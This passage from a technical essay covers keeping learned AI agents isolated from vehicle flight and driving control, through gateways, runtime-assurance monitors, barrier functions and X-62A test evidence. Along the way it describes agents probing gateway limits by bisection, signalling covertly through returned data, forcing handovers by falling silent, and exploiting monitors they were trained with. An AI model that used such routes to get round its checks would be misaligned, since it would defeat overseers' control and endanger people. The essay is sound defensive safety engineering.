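The DECOS project applied similar ideas to vehicles and other machines in which many subsystems share the same computers. In *Realization of Virtual Networks in the DECOS Integrated Architecture*, Obermaisser and Peti describe how each subsystem has its own virtual network, and all the virtual networks run over one physical network with a fixed schedule. A subsystem that sends too often should therefore use up only its own share of the network. But complete separation would be wasteful, since two subsystems may need the same sensor. In *Virtual Gateways in the DECOS Integrated Architecture*, Obermaisser, Peti and Kopetz (2005) add gateways that export selected information from one virtual network to another. Designers can use these to avoid duplicate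 equipment or to let one subsystem's data serve as a backup for another's.

On a vehicle with learned agents, the agent network and the control side would be separate subsystems. The gateway between them could keep a short table of the variables allowed to cross, each with the time of its last update. The flight controller would read the current target from this table at its own rate and treat any entry older than its accuracy interval as missing.

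### What flows back to the agents

Advisory agents need only a one-way link from the control side, but an agent that sends setpoints needs data to flow in both directions, because it must know where the aircraft is to plan a route. Two one-way links are safer than a single two-way exchange with acknowledgements, because acknowledgements would make the flight controller wait for the agents. Kopetz points out that a receiver that knows when a message is due can use its clock to detect that the message is missing, without any acknowledgement.

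The agents can learn about the gateway as well as the aircraft from the data returned to them. If the gateway reports each rejection and the rule behind it, an agent can find a limit by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Finding a maximum height between 0 and 100 metres to within 10 centimetres takes about 10 attempts, or 1.2 seconds at the route agent's usual pace. Without such reports, an agent can still learn the limit, but more slowly, by observing whether the aircraft follows the agent's setpoints.

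This learning is partly useful, because agents that know the limits have fewer messages rejected. But agents that earn rewards for speed will probably settle at the limit, so the control side has to be safe at the limit, not only at the moderate values an engineer might have expected.

The agents could also signal to one another through the data returned to them, as with the earlier waypoints that carry hidden bits. To make this harder, the gateway can report the last forwarded target only to the route agent, which needs it to recover from lost messages. The battery agent may manage with a position rounded to the nearest 10 metres, but the obstacle agent probably needs full precision, so some capacity for signalling will remain. Freezing the agents' learning during flight also helps, although an agent with a memory of recent inputs may still adapt if its training rewarded adapting.

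### Faults in the gateway itself

A lone gateway is a single point of failure. The usual remedy is to add copies, but the effect depends on how the designers combine them. Suppose that on any flight each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a forbidden message and the same chance of falling silent, and that the copies fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance that a forbidden message gets through | Chance that the agents are cut off |
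|---|---|---|
| One gateway | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, either may pass a message | About 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two, both must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Three, two must agree | About 3 in 1,000,000 | About 3 in 1,000,000 |

The redundant networks in the ECSS draft can accept the first valid copy of a message to arrive, which suits data that must get through. For isolation, two gateways that must agree are better than two that can each act alone, because the control side has to work when no messages arrive anyway. The control side should compare the gateways' outputs itself, since a separate comparing device would be a new single point of failure.

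As with the voting agents, these figures don't hold if the copies share a fault, and gateways with identical software share every software fault. Separate teams can write the two programs, but both programs will be wrong if the teams work from the same wrong rule.

A wrong rule may look reasonable. If the gateway enforces a minimum height of 20 metres above the take-off point, and the ground along the power line rises by 25 metres, a permitted target can be 5 metres underground. Kopetz notes that connecting software can resolve differences in format, but people have to resolve differences in what the numbers mean. Engineers should therefore write down the unit, zero point and positive direction for each value. Someone who didn't write the rules should then compare them with the safety analysis of the control side.

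An update may make correct rules too permissive. In the "Free-Fall" attack on a Tesla, which Kalli Valappil and colleagues analyse, researchers entered through the car's Wi-Fi and web browser and eventually replaced the gateway's rules. The car had checked only the name of the new software file. They could then manipulate messages for the brakes and steering. A digital signature defends against this kind of attack, but it proves only who issued an update, so the manufacturer may still loosen the rules by mistake or for convenience. The panda, for example, has a setting labelled "unsafe" that lets the driver press the accelerator without cancelling openpilot's control. Its developers added the setting because two competing systems allow this.

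Before engineers install new rules, a program can compare them with the old ones. If every new range lies within the old one and the update adds no senders, message types or modes, the existing safety analysis still covers the messages that can get through. Otherwise engineers have to extend the analysis before installing the update. Kopetz also recommends separate interfaces for a component's normal service, its diagnosis and its configuration. In a gateway built this way, nothing that arrives on the agents' links can change a rule.

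The parser, the part of the gateway that reads incoming bytes, is especially exposed because it handles data before later checks approve it. Kalli Valappil and colleagues planted memory flaws in a sample program and sent it packets with out-of-range data. Protections added by the compiler kept the resulting errors from spreading. In a separate measurement, such protections raised a program's running time from 2,146 processor cycles to between 2,356 and 2,738, an increase of 10 to 28 per cent. The researchers tested the program in a virtual Linux system, not in a car.

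Protections like these often work by stopping the program, so an attack that would have taken over the gateway stops it from passing messages instead. Simple messages reduce the risk further. If every setpoint has the same length and no optional parts, the parser can be short enough for engineers to check line by line.

### Silence and fallback

Several of these remedies make it more likely that the control side receives nothing from the agents, which is safe only if the vehicle can manage without them. Suppose the control side depends on the agents to avoid wires, because only the obstacle agent can detect them. When that agent warns of a wire, the route agent responds with a sharp change of target. If the gateway rejects the change as too large, the aircraft continues toward its previous target and hits the wire.

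Kopetz describes a similar problem in a car with electronic brakes, where a computer at each wheel exchanges messages with the others. If one computer crashes, its brake goes to a defined state, such as letting the wheel run free, and the other three redistribute the braking force. The time this takes is critical to safety. In a more awkward case, only a computer's outgoing link fails. The others treat it as crashed, but it still receives their messages and keeps operating normally.

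When the gateway blocks their commands, the agents still receive measurements and continue planning, and perhaps learning, as if those commands had an effect. The control side should notify them of the block, but the fallback must work without their cooperation.

#### Timeouts and last values

The stopping distance determines how long the control side can wait. Suppose the aircraft flies at speed *v*, the backup controller can brake at *a*, and the nearest obstacle may be a distance *d* away. A timeout *T* is short enough if

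*vT* + *v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *d*.

At 5 metres per second, with braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and 8 metres of clear space, *T* can be at most 0.6 seconds, or five of the route agent's usual intervals. At 3 metres per second, *T* can be about 2 seconds, so limiting speed near obstacles also lets the aircraft tolerate more lost messages.

Only a message that passes every check should restart the timer. If rejected messages also restarted it, a flood of them could prevent the backup controller from ever taking over.

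Until the timeout expires, the flight controller uses the last value it received. With a position setpoint this is often harmless, because the aircraft reaches the target and hovers. With a velocity setpoint the aircraft would keep flying, so the controller should reduce the speed towards zero as the value ages. On a car, a steering angle that was right in a steady bend may be wrong a second later, when the road straightens.

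#### Handover to the backup controller

The backup controller should be running before it is needed, computing commands from current measurements without sending them, so that it can start from the aircraft's actual speed and tilt when it takes over. It must also work without information that only the agents supply. For example, a backup that can't detect wires shouldn't fly straight home, but it can retrace the path the aircraft just flew, which was clear a short time ago.

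The conditions for returning control to the agents should be stricter than those for taking it away. If one valid message were enough to regain control, agents that failed every few seconds would cause the aircraft to switch back and forth between two controllers. The control side could require 10 seconds of valid messages before it hands control back and, after the third handover, disconnect the agents until landing.

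Under these rules, the agents still have some influence over when the backup controller takes over, because they can trigger a handover by sending nothing. They might do so in a strong gust, or at full speed beside a pylon. Engineers therefore have to show that the backup controller can take over safely at any moment when the agents are in charge.

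## Permitted commands that do harm, and the checks on the control side

A gateway compares each message with fixed limits and with earlier messages. Whether a command is safe also depends on how the vehicle is moving, how its controllers respond and what is in front of it, and the message contains none of that. So even a gateway that works perfectly will pass some harmful commands.

### Small commands at the wrong rhythm

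The van's agents send heading setpoints, measured from the direction of the road. The gateway accepts any heading within 5 degrees of the road and any change of up to 5 degrees per second. After a disturbance, the steering loop makes the van's heading swing from side to side once every 4 seconds until the swing dies away. The damping ratio ζ measures how quickly the swing decays. With ζ = 0.1, each full swing is about 53 per cent as large as the one before.

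Commands that swing at the same rhythm add a little to every swing. Engineers often model such a loop as a second-order system, which behaves like a weight on a spring with some friction. At its worst frequency, this system amplifies commands by

1 / (2ζ√(1 − ζ²)) = 1 / (2 × 0.1 × √0.99) ≈ 5.

Suppose the heading setpoints move smoothly between 2 degrees left and 2 degrees right, completing a cycle every 4 seconds. They never change faster than 3.1 degrees per second, so the gateway passes them all. The van's heading builds to a swing of about 10 degrees each way, and reaches half that swing in under 5 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the van weaves 2.2 metres to each side and leaves its lane. If it had followed the commands exactly, it would have weaved only 0.4 metres.

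Tightening the range check is a poor remedy, because the gateway would have to limit setpoints to 0.4 degrees to keep the swing within 2 degrees, and a lane change at that angle would take about 25 seconds. Increasing the damping works much better, since the amplification is only about 1.15 at a damping ratio (ζ) of 0.5. But a heavier load, a worn part or late messages can reduce the damping. By a common rule of thumb, ζ is about a hundredth of the phase margin in degrees, so in a loop with a crossover frequency of 0.25 hertz, an extra delay of 0.44 seconds would reduce ζ from 0.5 to 0.1.

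### A permitted speed with too little room

The van's speed limit is 25 metres per second. The agents ask for 20, and the gateway passes the command. A new command takes 0.5 seconds to act, and the van can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

to stop. If a car has stalled 40 metres ahead, the van hits it at 6.3 metres per second even if the control side orders full braking at once.

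A speed limit of 19.1 metres per second would have prevented this collision. But with an obstacle 10 metres away, the limit would have to be 8.4 metres per second, which is far too slow for an open road. The limit has to change with the distance to any obstacle ahead, so the control side has to measure that distance with sensors the agents can't alter.

### Feedback through the vehicle's motion

Agents choose their commands partly from sensor readings, which depend on how earlier commands moved the vehicle. Suppose the inspection multicopter's camera points straight ahead and sees 15 degrees above and below centre. The obstacle agent reports a wire at the aircraft's own height, the route agent pulls the target back, and the flight controller brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The multicopter brakes by tilting its nose up about 17 degrees, so the wire drops out of the bottom of the image.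 The obstacle agent now reports clear air, and the route agent moves the target forward again. The nose comes down and the wire reappears, closer than before.

Every setpoint in this sequence can satisfy the gateway's rules. The loop runs through the aircraft's motion, so disconnecting the agents from one another wouldn't break it.

A loop like this can settle at a resonance even though no agent aims for one. Suppose the van's agents try to correct its swing by turning the setpoint 0.2 degrees against each degree of heading error, but respond one second late. If the van swings once every 4 seconds, that delay is a quarter of a cycle, and the steering loop adds another quarter. The correction therefore arrives half a cycle late and pushes the van in the direction it is already swinging. The steering loop multiplies the push by 5, and since 0.2 × 5 = 1, the swing never dies away. At half that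 frequency, the steering loop multiplies it by only 1.3, so the same response would let the swing fade.

People can also be part of such a loop. The survey *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes NASA flights between 2006 and 2008 in which a neural network adapted an aircraft's controls while a pilot flew it. When control surfaces had faults, the results ranged from slightly better pitch response to occasional "pilot-induced" roll oscillations, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft rolling from side to side. The network may have contributed, because a pilot has to relearn how an aircraft responds when its response changes.

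### How runtime assurance works

Premise 4 makes the control side responsible for all these cases. Runtime assurance is the usual way to handle them. The factsheet AFRL's *Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft (STARS)* compares it to a safety filter on an AI controller's output. In each cycle, for example every 0.1 seconds, a monitor on the control side takes these steps:

1. It uses current measurements and a model of the vehicle to predict the state that the requested command would lead to.
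2. It tests whether that state belongs to the safe set, the states from which the vehicle can still avoid breaking a limit.
3. If the state belongs to the set, the monitor passes the command unchanged.
4. If not, the monitor changes the command just enough to keep the vehicle in the safe set, or switches to a backup controller.

*Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy* (Husain and Porter, 2017), an early proposal for a combat aircraft with learned control, had a simpler filter. A neural network would weigh and combine suggestions from several control programs, some of them also neural networks. Husain and Porter conceded that it might be impossible to guarantee what such a system would do, so they added an action filter with a hard "not to exceed" boundary. The paper presents a concept and reports no test results.

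Like the gateway's range check, a fixed boundary of this kind would pass both of the van's harmful commands. The proposed design also stores the filter's limits in the same database as the maps and mission data that the system updates in flight. To satisfy premise 2, engineers would have to prevent the learned programs from overwriting those limits.

#### Simplex

Nesti and colleagues' pendulum monitor uses Simplex, a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. The safety proof needs to cover only the simple backup controller and the rule for switching to it, so engineers can replace the complex controller without repeating the proof.

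On the van, the simple controller could brake fully and stay in its lane. It can recover as long as *d*, the distance to the nearest obstacle, is at least 0.5*v* + *v*²/12, where *v* is the van's speed. At 20 metres per second, the agents keep control until the van is about 43 metres from the stalled car, or 45 metres if the monitor predicts one 0.1-second step ahead. The pendulum monitor made no such prediction. The van stops in time, but it has to brake as hard as it can.

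#### Barrier functions

A barrier function allows a gentler response. It is a number *h* that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the van, *h* can be the distance that would be left between the van and the obstacle if the van braked fully now:

*h* = *d* − 0.5*v* − *v*²/12.

The monitor accepts a command only if

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) *h*(state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

The van may therefore use up at most a fraction γ of its remaining margin in each step. After *k* steps, *h* is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above.

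When the stalled car is 60 metres ahead and the van is travelling at 20 metres per second, *h* is 16.7 metres. Holding that speed for 0.1 seconds would reduce *h* to 14.7 metres. With γ = 0.1, the condition requires at least 15.0 metres, so the monitor does not let the van hold its speed. Slowing at about 1 metre per second squared is enough if the monitor applies the condition to the moment when the command takes effect. A larger γ lets the van start slowing later. With γ = 0.1, it must start about 63 metres from the car, but with γ = 1 it can wait until about 45 metres.

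The monitor also relies on an acceptable command always being available. On the van, full braking qualifies, because each metre travelled also shortens the remaining stopping distance by a metre, leaving *h* unchanged. But if the van first detects the stalled car at 40 metres, *h* is already −3.3 and no command can prevent the collision. The control side should therefore treat the edge of its sensor range as a possible obstacle. With a 40-metre range, this limits the van to 19.1 metres per second.

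When several commands are acceptable, the monitor can choose the one closest to the agents' request. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, call this filtering. They distinguish it from switching, which uses a planned safety manoeuvre and then returns control, and from latched designs, which keep control until the vehicle meets set conditions. Their filter solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle:

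minimise ‖*u*desired − *u*‖², subject to d*h*ᵢ/d*t* + α(*h*ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every limit *i*.

Here *u* is the command, and α is an increasing function that is zero when *h* is zero. The formula is the continuous version of the condition with γ, and it requires *h* to fall more and more slowly as the vehicle approaches a limit.

An aircraft's safe set is harder to write down than the van's. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, calculate it by simulation. From the aircraft's current state, their software simulates a level 180-degree turn, which serves as the backup manoeuvre. The margin is the smallest value of *h* during the simulated turn, or zero or less if the aircraft can't complete the turn. The software then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

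*u* = (1 − λ) *u*pilot + λ *u*backup, where λ = e^(−β × margin).

The pilot has control far from every limit, where λ is close to 0. As the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. A smaller β makes the blending start earlier.

### What these guarantees assume

Simplex and barrier functions both depend on accurate estimates of the vehicle's state. Suppose the van's distance reading could be 2 metres too long and its speed reading 0.5 metres per second too low. At an indicated 20 metres per second, it would need a distance reading of about 47 metres, instead of 43, to be sure of stopping in time. Engineers can add this margin only if they know how large the errors can be. If the agents can influence the readings, there may be no useful limit on the errors, so the monitor needs its own sensors.

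The model of the vehicle must also be accurate enough. Suppose the monitor assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared, but the road is wet and the van manages only 4. If the monitor orders full braking only when its calculated margin reaches zero, the van hits the stalled car at 11.5 metres per second. A model doesn't have to be exact. Singletary and colleagues model a fighter jet as a point, leave out wind and simplify the actuators. But engineers have to test how far the real vehicle departs from the model.

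The backup controller needs a safe state it can reach. A van stopped in its own lane may be safe in a town but not on a railway crossing. In a level turn at bank angle φ, an aircraft's turning radius is *V*²/(*g* tan φ), where *V* is its speed and *g* is gravitational acceleration. At 150 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, the radius is about 1.3 kilometres, so a 180-degree turn needs about 2.6 kilometres of clear airspace to one side. In a narrower corridor, a backup controller that made this turn would take the aircraft across the boundary.

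There must also be enough time to switch. A van travelling at 20 metres per second moves another 2 metres if a calculation finishes 0.1 seconds late. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of it, no monitor can stop the van in time. Engineers therefore have to specify which sudden events their safety claim covers, including how close and how fast a new obstacle may appear.

### A hazard analysis of the whole arrangement

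Even when these assumptions hold, the parts of a runtime-assurance system can interfere with one another. Hobbs and colleagues looked for such problems in Have Leash, a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies one aircraft into formation behind a crewed leader. For each signal, they asked what could happen if a component sent it wrongly, failed to send it, sent it too early or too late, kept sending it for too long, or stopped too soon.

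The neural network sends its command to a runtime-assurance filter that handles collision avoidance and airspace boundaries. The filter passes a safe command to a control selector, which also receives commands continuously from a safety pilot. A separate envelope monitor watches values such as speed and the angle at which the wings meet the air. The selector normally sends the filtered command to the aircraft, but it switches to the pilot's if the pilot asks for control, the envelope monitor detects a violation, or the filter fails or stops sending commands.

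| Signal | Unsafe interaction | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network to filter | The command is missing or out of step | Share one clock; use the last command, or maintain the current manoeuvre if there is none |
| Filter to selector | The safe command arrives too late, or in feet per second when the selector expects knots | Finish within part of the time allowed; agree units and format |
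| Filter to selector | The safe command would break an envelope limit | Design the filter to work within the envelope monitor's limits |
| Aircraft to all components | A wrong position misleads the network and the filter together | Check whether readings are plausible; have the pilot look outside |
| Envelope monitor to selector | A fault prevents the switch | Default to the pilot |
| Crew to filter | The crew turns the filter back on after the aircraft has crossed a boundary | Check the aircraft's position and warn the crew first |

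To avoid a collision, the filter may command a turn that exceeds the envelope monitor's limits. The monitor then takes control away in the middle of the manoeuvre, even though both components are working as designed. The filter also doesn't account for the leader's jet wash, so it can keep the aircraft safely separated and still steer it into air turbulent enough to cause a loss of control.

If the filter reuses the network's last command, it also needs a time limit like the gateway's limit on the age of setpoints.

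The analysis covers a test flight with a person on board, and many of its recommendations end with the safety pilot taking over. An uncrewed vehicle needs a backup controller instead, with an independent way to notice that the shared position data are wrong. A pilot can do this by looking out of the window, which is hard to replace with a simple, verified program. Hobbs and colleagues treat their detailed requirements as preliminary and leave acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms for later design work.

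### Evidence from the X-62A and newer flights

The best flight evidence comes from the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. It has a form of runtime assurance built in. If an experimental controller exceeds limits narrower than the aircraft's own, the system turns the controller off and returns control to the safety pilot.

AI agents piloted the X-62A on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to AFRL. In 2023, agents fought simulated dogfights against crewed F-16s, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that safety pilots could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights. This is a good sign for the agents, but it also means the dogfights left the safeguard largely untested.

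The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights. Such rapid changes, like the overnight updates that Shield AI expects, are a reason to use a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agents.

#### A filter that a pilot tried to defeat

Singletary and colleagues tested their blending filter on the X-62A in September 2024. In five flights with 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and load factor (the force on the aircraft and pilot as a multiple of normal gravity). The filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test and inside the airspace boundary in the boundary tests. In one test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits for 10 minutes.

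The load factor exceeded its limit of 4 *g* by fractions of a *g*. The filter had limited the command correctly, but the real actuators responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the commanded limit or using a better actuator model. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests, and they propose further limits on pitch and on the angle of the wings to the airflow.

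The tests are good evidence for premise 4 because the pilot was trying to defeat the filter. But a person can't time commands as precisely as a program can, and the 14 test points cover very few of the sequences that a network of agents could produce. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety software, so independent tests would be valuable.

A related filter has supervised a learned controller, but only in simulation. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew a detailed model of the X-62A towards another aircraft, and the filter produced an evasive manoeuvre. The model came from flight data and included time delays, so the result is more useful than one from a simple model, but it still can't show how the real aircraft would respond.

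#### Tests announced in 2026

AI agents had harder tasks in the newer flights. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes an agent that directly controlled the aircraft through more than 100 test points of simulated missile evasion. Engineers could correct the software and load it onto the aircraft within hours. Test pilots were on board to disengage the agent if necessary.

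By April 2026, agents had also completed 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). In the earlier dogfights, people locked onto the targets while the AI flew. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the AI did both in the intercepts, using an infrared sensor to lock on. The aircraft's motion therefore affected the agent's next input, because each turn changed the sensor's view of the target.

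Another test programme that April, HAVE HOLIDAYS, was more relevant to the isolation argument. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes tests of safety rules meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users. The programme also installed an agent from an outside supplier. Kohler gives no results for the rules, so it is unclear whether they ever had to override an agent.

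In July 2026, the US military research agency DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 from a separate test fleet, with a person supervising. None of these accounts reports results from an active filter overriding a learned agent in flight, or from several agents sharing control of one aircraft. The published evidence covers filters that worked against a human pilot and agents that flew well under human supervision, but not yet a filter that restrains a misbehaving network of agents.

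### When interventions become too frequent

One objection to runtime assurance is that frequent interventions may create new oscillations, and Singletary and colleagues' flights provide some support for it. As the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down because control kept shifting between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. A stronger blending rule would probably have reduced the bouncing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits. Designers have less reason to preserve that control for learned agents, so they can choose the stronger rule.

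Abrupt switching can be worse, because two controllers that are each stable on their own can still make a swing grow if control passes between them at the wrong moments. The safety proof must therefore cover repeated handovers as well as a single recovery. The 10-second rule for returning control to the agents reduces this risk by keeping the backup controller in charge for a minimum time.

The objection that interventions make the agents useless is often harder to answer. Suppose a monitor on the weaving van replaces the agents' headings with the direction of the road whenever the swing reaches 5 degrees, and returns control to the agents when the swing falls to 1 degree. With a damping ratio of 0.1, the swing takes about 10 seconds to fall that far. If the agents then resume the same rhythm, it can reach 5 degrees again in less than 4 seconds. The agents would control the heading for only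 about a quarter of the time, and the van would sway throughout.

In this case, engineers should improve the damping, because a poor steering loop is causing the interventions. In other cases, the safe set may be too cautious. Singletary and colleagues' filter began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, and they suggest a better backup manoeuvre or different blending. On the van, cutting the delay from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds would shorten the stopping distance at 20 metres per second by 6 metres and let the agents keep control for longer. If interventions remain frequent after such improvements, the agents are probably unsuited to the task.

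Training agents with the monitor active may reduce interventions, but it can also teach them to rely on it. An agent rewarded for speed could always request 25 metres per second and leave the braking to the monitor. The van might stay safe, but it would depend on the monitor so often that any error in the monitor's model would matter on every trip. A penalty for each intervention would discourage this reliance. The plan for Have Leash includes flights with two neural networks, one trained with runtime assurance and one without, so engineers could compare how often each needs correcting.

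## What would show that the isolation holds

Isolation is attractive mainly because it leaves engineers less to prove. Nobody can yet prove what a group of interacting learned agents will do. In *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025) discuss agents that would run telecommunications networks. They hold that only simulation and testing can assess such a system as a whole, and that existing testing methods aren't powerful enough. With isolation, the safety case rests on the gateway, its separation from everything else and the checks on the control side, all of which engineers design and can analyse.

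The gateway is the only small one of these three parts, since its rules fit on a page. The separation involves every cable, cache and radio on the vehicle, and the control-side checks need a model of how the vehicle moves.

### Why operating hours cannot settle it

The simplest evidence would be a long record of safe operation. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, so that the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that λ is below *p*, engineers need enough hours that a rate of *p* would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing no failures:

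e^(−*pT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln 20 / *p* ≈ 3/*p*.

*The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform* (Annighoefer, Reinhart and colleagues, 2021) explains that a large civil aircraft may have at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and that no single fault may cause one. Demonstrating this rate by flying would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Annighoefer and colleagues call such tests infeasible, which is why aviation relies on audited development and safety analysis instead.

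Cars have the same problem, though their safety target is less demanding. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they kill people no more often than American drivers do.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, so every update to the agents restarts the count of hours. The count carries over only if the isolation argument already holds, and in that case the hours aren't needed to prove isolation.

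Operating hours are more useful as evidence when a higher failure rate is acceptable. If a small drone is allowed one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, 100 drones can collect the necessary 30,000 hours by flying 300 hours each.

A gateway can also process far more messages on a test bench than in the air. The route agent on the inspection multicopter sends a setpoint every 120 milliseconds, or 30,000 an hour, so 3 billion flight hours correspond to 90 trillion messages. A hundred copies of the gateway, each handling 100,000 messages a second, would process that many in about 104 days. But the result would apply only if the test messages resembled what the agents will send in service, and emergent behaviour makes that hard to know. A proof covering every possible message avoids this problem.

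### A bound with three terms

The agents can cause harm despite the isolation in three ways. They may influence the control side by a bypass route (*B*), a gateway fault may let through something forbidden (*G*), or the control-side checks may fail to catch a harmful sequence of permitted commands or a harmful silence (*C*). The probability of harm is therefore at most the sum of the three:

P(harm) ≤ P(*B*) + P(*G*) + P(*C*).

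*B* corresponds to a failure of premise 1, *G* to a failure of premise 2 or 3, and *C* to a failure of premise 4. The bound leaves out control-side faults unrelated to the agents, such as the autopilot error that crashed the YFQ-42A.

Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities per flight hour are 1 in a million for *B*, 1 in a billion for *G* and 10 in a million for *C*. The total is about 11 in a million. Making the gateway a thousand times more reliable lowers the total by less than 0.01 per cent, while halving *C* lowers it by 45 per cent. A flawless gateway can therefore leave the vehicle almost as dangerous as before, and the money is better spent on reducing the largest term.

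#### Why independence is a dangerous assumption

The sum holds even if the three events tend to happen together. But engineers can get one of its terms wrong if they estimate it by multiplying the probabilities of events that aren't independent.

Suppose the agents produce a harmful sequence that the gateway permits once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor on the control side misses 1 such sequence in 1,000. Harmful sequences then get past the monitor once in a million hours. Suppose the agents are then trained with the monitor active and lose reward whenever it intervenes, which removes 99.9 per cent of the sequences it catches but none of those it misses. The agents now produce about 2 harmful sequences in a million hours, and the monitor misses half of them, so the hazard is still 1 in a million hours. An engineer who multiplies the new rate by the old miss rate gets 2 in a billion hours,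 which is 500 times too low.

Coordination among the agents can have a similar effect without further training. If the monitor shares a chip with the agents, it may be slowest in cluttered places, where they compute the most and plan the tightest turns.

Even programs written separately from the same specification tend to fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, ran a million tests on 27 versions of a program, each written by different people. Several versions failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

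### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The software has a stated property for every input | Whether the property is the right one; hardware faults; usually timing |
| Worst-case timing analysis | An upper limit on response time | Delays from hardware effects missing from the model |
| Fault injection | How the real system responds to chosen faults | Faults that nobody injected |
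| Simulation with disruptive agents | Permitted sequences that break a safety limit | Sequences the search missed; differences from the real vehicle |
| In-service monitoring | Rates of common warning signs | Failures too rare to have happened yet |

#### Formal proof

The best-known proof of this kind concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel that can keep partitions apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. A computer checked the proof, which ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the code, and the verification found another 144.

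At the same effort per line, a 500-line gateway would take about 14 person-months. Effort isn't strictly proportional to code length, but the estimate suggests that a full proof of a gateway is feasible. No comparable proof exists for a network of learned agents, partly because nobody can completely specify what the agents should do.

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) later proved a property much closer to premise 1. *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* shows that a suitably configured kernel enforces a version of Rushby's noninterference, in which information flows between partitions only through permitted channels. The proof applies to the 8,830 lines of C the kernel then had. It assumes that the compiler, hardware, start-up code and assembly code are correct. It doesn't cover timing channels, so it can't rule out delays that agents may cause by competing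 for a cache.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes how the kernel was also flown on Boeing's uncrewed Little Bird helicopter. Professional attackers who started with full control of a Linux system in one partition could not break out of that partition. This is good evidence about *B* for software routes on that computer, but it doesn't cover the rest of the vehicle's wiring.

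A proof for the multicopter's gateway would have to show that every message the gateway sends satisfies its rules on type, range and rate of change, whatever bytes the agents send. It would not show that the approved area had been entered correctly.

#### Worst-case timing analysis

A timing analysis calculates an upper limit on a program's running time by adding up the times along its slowest possible path, including the slowest memory accesses. A gateway without loops or variable-length messages suits this analysis because it has few paths. Kernels are harder to analyze, but Blackham, Shi and colleagues (2011) calculated such limits for seL4 in *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel*, and found that its small size and restricted coding style helped.

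The calculated limit is usually higher than anything engineers measure, because they have to assume the worst case wherever they lack information. On a chip with several busy cores, the limit may be too high to be useful, which is another reason to give the controller its own chip.

#### Fault injection

In fault injection, engineers deliberately disrupt a working system, for example by flipping bits in its memory, delaying its messages or cutting its power. Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues (2003) did this to a time-triggered network in *Evaluation of Fault Handling of the Time-Triggered Architecture with Bus and Star Topology*. When the computers shared a bus, errors in one could spread to healthy ones. Central guardians in a star-shaped network contained these errors, which supports putting the guard outside the computer it restrains.

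Fault injection can provide evidence of very low failure rates because engineers don't have to wait for faults to occur. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen faults lets a forbidden message through the gateway, the 3/*n* rule gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 3 in 10,000 such faults would do so. If hardware faults occur once in 100,000 hours, the rate Annighoefer and colleagues give as realistic, forbidden messages would get through fewer than 3 times in a billion hours. The calculation assumes that the injected faults resemble real ones, and it doesn't cover design errors.

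Random injection can also miss the cases that matter most. *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested self-driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu in simulation. Several weeks of random injection found no safety-critical faults, while a tool that used a learned model to choose promising faults and moments found 561 in less than four hours. The paper tested driving software, not a gateway, but the same limitation applies. Random injection is a fair test against failing hardware but a poor one against agents whose training may lead them to the rare moments that a random sample misses.

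#### Simulation with disruptive agents

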